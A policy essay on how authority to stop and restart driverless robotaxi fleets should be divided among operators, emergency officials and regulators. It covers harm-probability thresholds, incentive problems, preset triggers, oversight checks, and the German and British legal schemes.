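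Authority can also pass to someone else as an emergency grows. In *Regulating Robotaxis*, Smith and Wansley (2026) propose that emergency officials temporarily control how robotaxis are used in an evacuation. Companies would have to prioritize requests from the evacuation zone and carry those passengers free, and the government could reimburse the companies. Officials with this power could send cars towards danger as well as keep them away, which matters if many residents no longer own a car.

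Dividing authority this way uses each holder's knowledge, but it can leave nobody acting. A dispatcher may assume the operator has already pulled its cars back, while the operator waits for the dispatcher to ask. The rules therefore need to name one party that must act if nobody else does. For a fault that affects the whole fleet, this should be the operator, since it will often be the only party that knows about the fault.

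### How likely must harm be?

Suppose an operator suspects a fault. Let p be the chance that it causes serious harm before anyone can reconsider, H the size of that harm, and C the cost of stopping. Leaving the cars running costs p × H on average, so stopping is better when:

p × H > C, or p > C/H

Suppose, for illustration, that C is 1 and H is 100, so the threshold is 1%. If the risk is just above that, the operator should stop the cars even though there is a nearly 99% chance that nothing would have happened. Most justified stops will therefore look unnecessary afterwards, and a reviewer shouldn't count each of them as a mistake.

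However, the people deciding may not bear all of those losses. An operator that bears the whole loss from stopping but only a fifth of the harm weighs 1 against 20, so it stops only when the chance of harm is above 5%. An official who is blamed for all the harm but only a tenth of the lost service weighs 0.1 against 100, and orders a stop when the chance is above 0.1%.

| Chance of harm | Best decision overall | Operator's decision | Official's decision |
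|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | Keep running | Keep running | Keep running |
| 0.5% | Keep running | Keep running | Stop |
| 3% | Stop | Keep running | Stop |
| 6% | Stop | Stop | Stop |

If either the official or the operator may stop the fleet alone, the official's 0.1% threshold applies. If both must agree, the operator's 5% threshold applies, so sharing the power doesn't average out their errors.

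Correcting the incentives would be better. If penalties and lawsuits raised the operator's share of the harm from a fifth to a half, its threshold for stopping would fall from 5% to 2%. Charging a fire department for lost rides would raise its threshold, but no fire captain should be thinking about the department's budget while a building burns. Limiting the size of the stop a captain can order works better. If a six-block geofence costs 0.01, an overcautious captain can waste no more than that on each order.

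Now suppose that stopping leaves some cars in traffic lanes, where they delay ambulances and buses, which adds a cost of 2. C rises to 3, and the threshold to 3%. An operator that also bears a fifth of the delay cost compares 1.4 with 20 and stops only above 7%. The official's threshold depends on whom people blame for the delays. If they blame the order, the official compares 2.1 with 100 and stops above 2.1%, close to the correct 3%. If they blame only the robotaxi company, the official still stops at 0.1%, a thirtieth of the correct threshold.

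An operator that can park its cars clear of traffic does less harm by stopping them, so it can act on weaker evidence. Refusing new bookings does even less harm. If it does 0.2 units of harm and prevents 50, half the total, the threshold is 0.2/50, or 0.4%. An operator could reasonably refuse bookings on a suspicion too weak to justify taking its cars off the streets.

In a real emergency, nobody will know p or H precisely. If estimates of p range from 0.5% to 4%, the formula gives no clear answer. It's still useful for predicting which way each holder will err, and for showing that requiring near-certainty would be far too strict.

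### Easy to stop, harder to restart

In many factories, any worker may halt the production line, but someone has to check it before it starts again. Under the same rule, several people could order robotaxis to stop on suspicion of danger, but only someone who had seen evidence that the danger was over could lift the order.

The formula alone doesn't support this asymmetry, because if a 1% chance of harm is enough to stop the cars, any chance below 1% should be low enough to restart them. The better argument is that there is usually more time to gather evidence once the cars are safely parked. Someone may have two minutes to decide whether to stop the cars but days to decide whether to restart them.

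The more dangerous the original fault, the more evidence a restart needs that the repair works. Suppose the cars may restart only when the remaining chance of serious harm is below 1%. If a fault carried a 4% chance of serious harm and its repair is 80% likely to work, the remaining chance is 0.8%, and the cars can restart. If the original chance was 10%, the same repair leaves 2%, and the cars should stay parked until confidence in the repair exceeds 90%. The operator has a reason to overrate its own repair, and Waymo's failed freeway remedy shows that an operator can also be wrong in good faith. For a serious fault, someone outside the company should test the operator's estimate of whether the repair will work.

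Restarting a tenth of the fleet first doesn't change the threshold, because it reduces the benefits and the danger by roughly the same proportion. But it's a less dangerous way to find out whether the repair works.

The main objection is that a wrong stop can also injure people. A parked fleet can't help anyone escape a wildfire, and a stalled car can keep an ambulance from a patient. A difficult restart prolongs the harm. Suppose each evening without service does 1 unit of harm, and failing to stop the fleet when necessary does 100. If the regulator needs ten evenings to approve a restart, a stop does 10 units of harm instead of 1, so the probability that it is needed must exceed 10% rather than 1% to justify ordering it. A manager who knows this will hesitate to order a stop, even though the rule was meant to make stopping easy.

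The objection justifies demanding good evidence quickly, but not restarting on weak evidence. A regulator can say in advance what evidence it wants and set itself a deadline for deciding. The DMV has no deadline for deciding whether to lift a restriction.

The rule is much less useful for a single car. After a collision, the car should stay where it is until someone has checked underneath it. If it is blocking an ambulance, it should move as soon as the way is clear, without a long approval procedure. A human's permission also doesn't guarantee that a restart is safe. *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) cites the Austin school bus incident as one that a remote assistant triggered. A useful rule has to specify what the person must check before approving a restart.

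### Triggers set in advance

Stock exchanges decide in advance when to halt trading. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. Those halts apply only before 3:25 p.m., but a 20% fall at any time ends trading for the day. In March 2020, the 7% trigger halted trading on four days. Nobody had to decide during a panic whether to halt trading, and the exchanges could not be accused of favouring a particular trader.

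A robotaxi operator could publish similar triggers. As a hypothetical example, it could refuse new bookings once 5% of its cars in a city had waited more than two minutes for remote help, also park its empty cars at 10%, and withdraw the fleet at 20%. During San Francisco's power cut, Waymo's requests for help surged almost an hour before it suspended service, so such a trigger might have led it to suspend service sooner.

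The comparison with stock-market trading halts fails in several ways. A share index is public, but only the operator can count the cars waiting for help, and it may dispute what counts as waiting. A stopped robotaxi can block a street, which a trading halt doesn't do. A halt also gives traders time to think, which may be all they need, but a software fault is still there after 15 minutes, so a fixed time limit can't determine when robotaxis restart.

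People also change their behaviour as a trigger approaches. In January 2016, Chinese regulators dropped their own trading halts after four trading days, partly because traders seemed to be rushing to sell before a halt. A robotaxi company near its limit might press remote staff to clear cars to proceed too early. A count of waiting cars also would not have flagged the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian, so the operator would still need people who can order a stop on their own judgement.

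### Six checks and what each would catch

Checks on the power to stop do different jobs, and adding more of one won't make up for the lack of another:

| Check | Failure it would catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | An order that nobody admits giving, or that the operator carried out late | A stop that nobody ordered but should have |
| Time limits | An order that everyone has forgotten | An order that ends while the danger continues |
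| After-the-fact review | A habit of stopping too often or too late | The first mistake, which has already done its damage |
| Drills | A hotline, override or fleet command that doesn't work | A kind of emergency that nobody rehearsed |
| Independent audit | A company or agency that grades its own work too kindly | A fault that appears after the auditors leave |
| Liability for misuse | A stop ordered out of spite, for profit or to silence someone | An honest mistake |

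A useful log would record who gave the order, the reason, the area, when the operator received the order, and when the last car complied. Smith argues that safety data are credible only if they include failures and outsiders can obtain and verify them. Reviewers should therefore also look at near misses in which nobody ordered a stop, since a log of orders would cover only the cases in which officials acted.

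Drills are probably the most neglected of the six. Smith and Wansley want companies to take part in simulated emergencies, which would also serve as audits. Their scenarios include one-way evacuation routes, officers directing traffic by hand at hundreds of intersections, debris or water on the roads, and lost communications. SFMTA has found that companies cooperate best while a permit decision is pending, which suggests holding the drill before the regulator approves a larger fleet.

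A drill can also expose a badly designed control. Axios's *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026) recounts Cummings's example of drone operators who meant to launch a missile and shut down the engine instead. Someone issuing a fleet-wide command could make the same kind of mistake. The control room may also lose power or staff, so MITRE's *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned* (2025) recommends plans for alternative sites, staff shortages and computer disruptions.

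Companies must then act on what they learn. In December 2024, a federal advisory committee warned that driverless cars might handle traffic signals that had lost power badly, and might stop in dangerous places if a power cut slowed their contact with human advisers. San Francisco had its power cut a year later. The warning was a paragraph in a long report, and a drill with a deadline for fixing whatever went wrong would have been harder to overlook.

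Independent auditors should examine officials as well as companies, and no company or department should choose its own auditor. Auditors could compare a police department's geofences with its emergency records and ask why an order covered forty blocks. If firefighters could be sued for drawing a boundary two blocks too wide, some would draw none, so personal liability for misuse should be limited to deliberate abuse or extreme recklessness.

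### Germany names a person

Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in defined operating areas since July 28, 2021, provided that a human can intervene in an emergency, according to Luther's *Special Newsletter Autonomous Driving*. This person, called the technical supervisor, can deactivate the vehicle or enable manoeuvres from outside it, and the vehicle's registered keeper must buy liability insurance for the supervisor (Library of Congress, 2021). State authorities must approve each operating area, according to CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*.

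CMS writes that the supervisor must monitor the vehicle. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German and European Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a narrower duty. The supervisor doesn't have to watch constantly but must be able to receive an alert and then approve a manoeuvre or switch off the driving function. The vehicle's owner does this job unless they entrust it to someone else. A separate ordinance, reproduced by Verkehrslexikon, covers the duties of the manufacturer, the keeper and the supervisor.

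Naming a person makes correction easier because an investigator knows whom to question. It also avoids some of the American argument over whether remote staff have any responsibility for safety. Koopman rejects the companies' suggestion that remote staff have none, and sorts remote work into six roles, each with its own safety duties.

But the German supervisor will often work for the company that loses money when the car stops, and relies largely on the car's alerts. If the software fails to detect a problem, the supervisor may miss it too. The arrangement makes clear who can carry out a stop, but other rules are needed to establish when a police officer or a regulator may require one.

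### Britain divides the job

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* spreads the power more widely. One company, usually the developer, is responsible for whether the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. A licensed operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems on journeys where nobody in the vehicle is in charge of it. The same company may hold both roles. The government intends the full scheme to take effect in the second half of 2027.

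The transport secretary will be able to suspend a vehicle's authorisation without the company's agreement if the vehicle has broken an authorisation requirement, has committed a traffic infraction, or can no longer drive itself safely and legally everywhere it is authorised to. Suspicion of any of these is enough for a temporary suspension if the minister proposes to investigate. That suspension can't outlast the investigation, except briefly while the minister takes further action, and the company can appeal.

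This threshold is much lower than California's "imminent hazard" test. A single illegal turn could in principle justify suspending every vehicle of the same type, so much depends on the minister's restraint. The time limit makes the low threshold easier to accept, because suspicion is enough to stop the cars but firmer grounds are required to keep them off the road.

British police, and anyone else with the legal power to tell a driver to stop, will also be able to give the same direction to a driverless car, by any means its equipment could reasonably be expected to receive and react to. If the car does not comply, the law treats the direction as though an officer had given it to a driver, so the car may have committed a traffic infraction. An infraction is a ground for suspension, so one missed hand signal could take a whole type of vehicle off the road. Officers will also be able to seize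 a car that presents a danger or inconvenience to the public, once the government has made rules on what happens to seized cars.

Local authorities have a veto over some services. In England, a robotaxi service needs the consent of every taxi licensing authority in whose area it may operate, according to government guidance, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026). Bodies that run franchised bus networks have a similar veto over services that resemble buses. An authority has six weeks to decide, and it counts as having consented if it doesn't answer or if it refuses without giving written reasons. An authority doesn't have to judge whether the car can drive safely, which is a job for national agencies.

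The deadline and the written reasons are good checks on a local veto, because a council can't block a service by doing nothing. But a route through three licensing areas still needs three consents, though ministers don't expect services to cross licensing boundaries during the pilot period.

The permit regulations came into force on May 15, 2026, according to the University of Warwick's *Expert comment*. Permits can last up to five years, but the first will run for only about 12 to 18 months, as Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport published government response to consultation on automated passenger services* reports. A short permit is a slow way to stop a service, because the company has to make its case again to continue. In the meantime, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency monitors the service and can suspend the permit. A council that has agreed to the service and then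 finds robotaxis blocking its bus lanes will have to complain to the agency.
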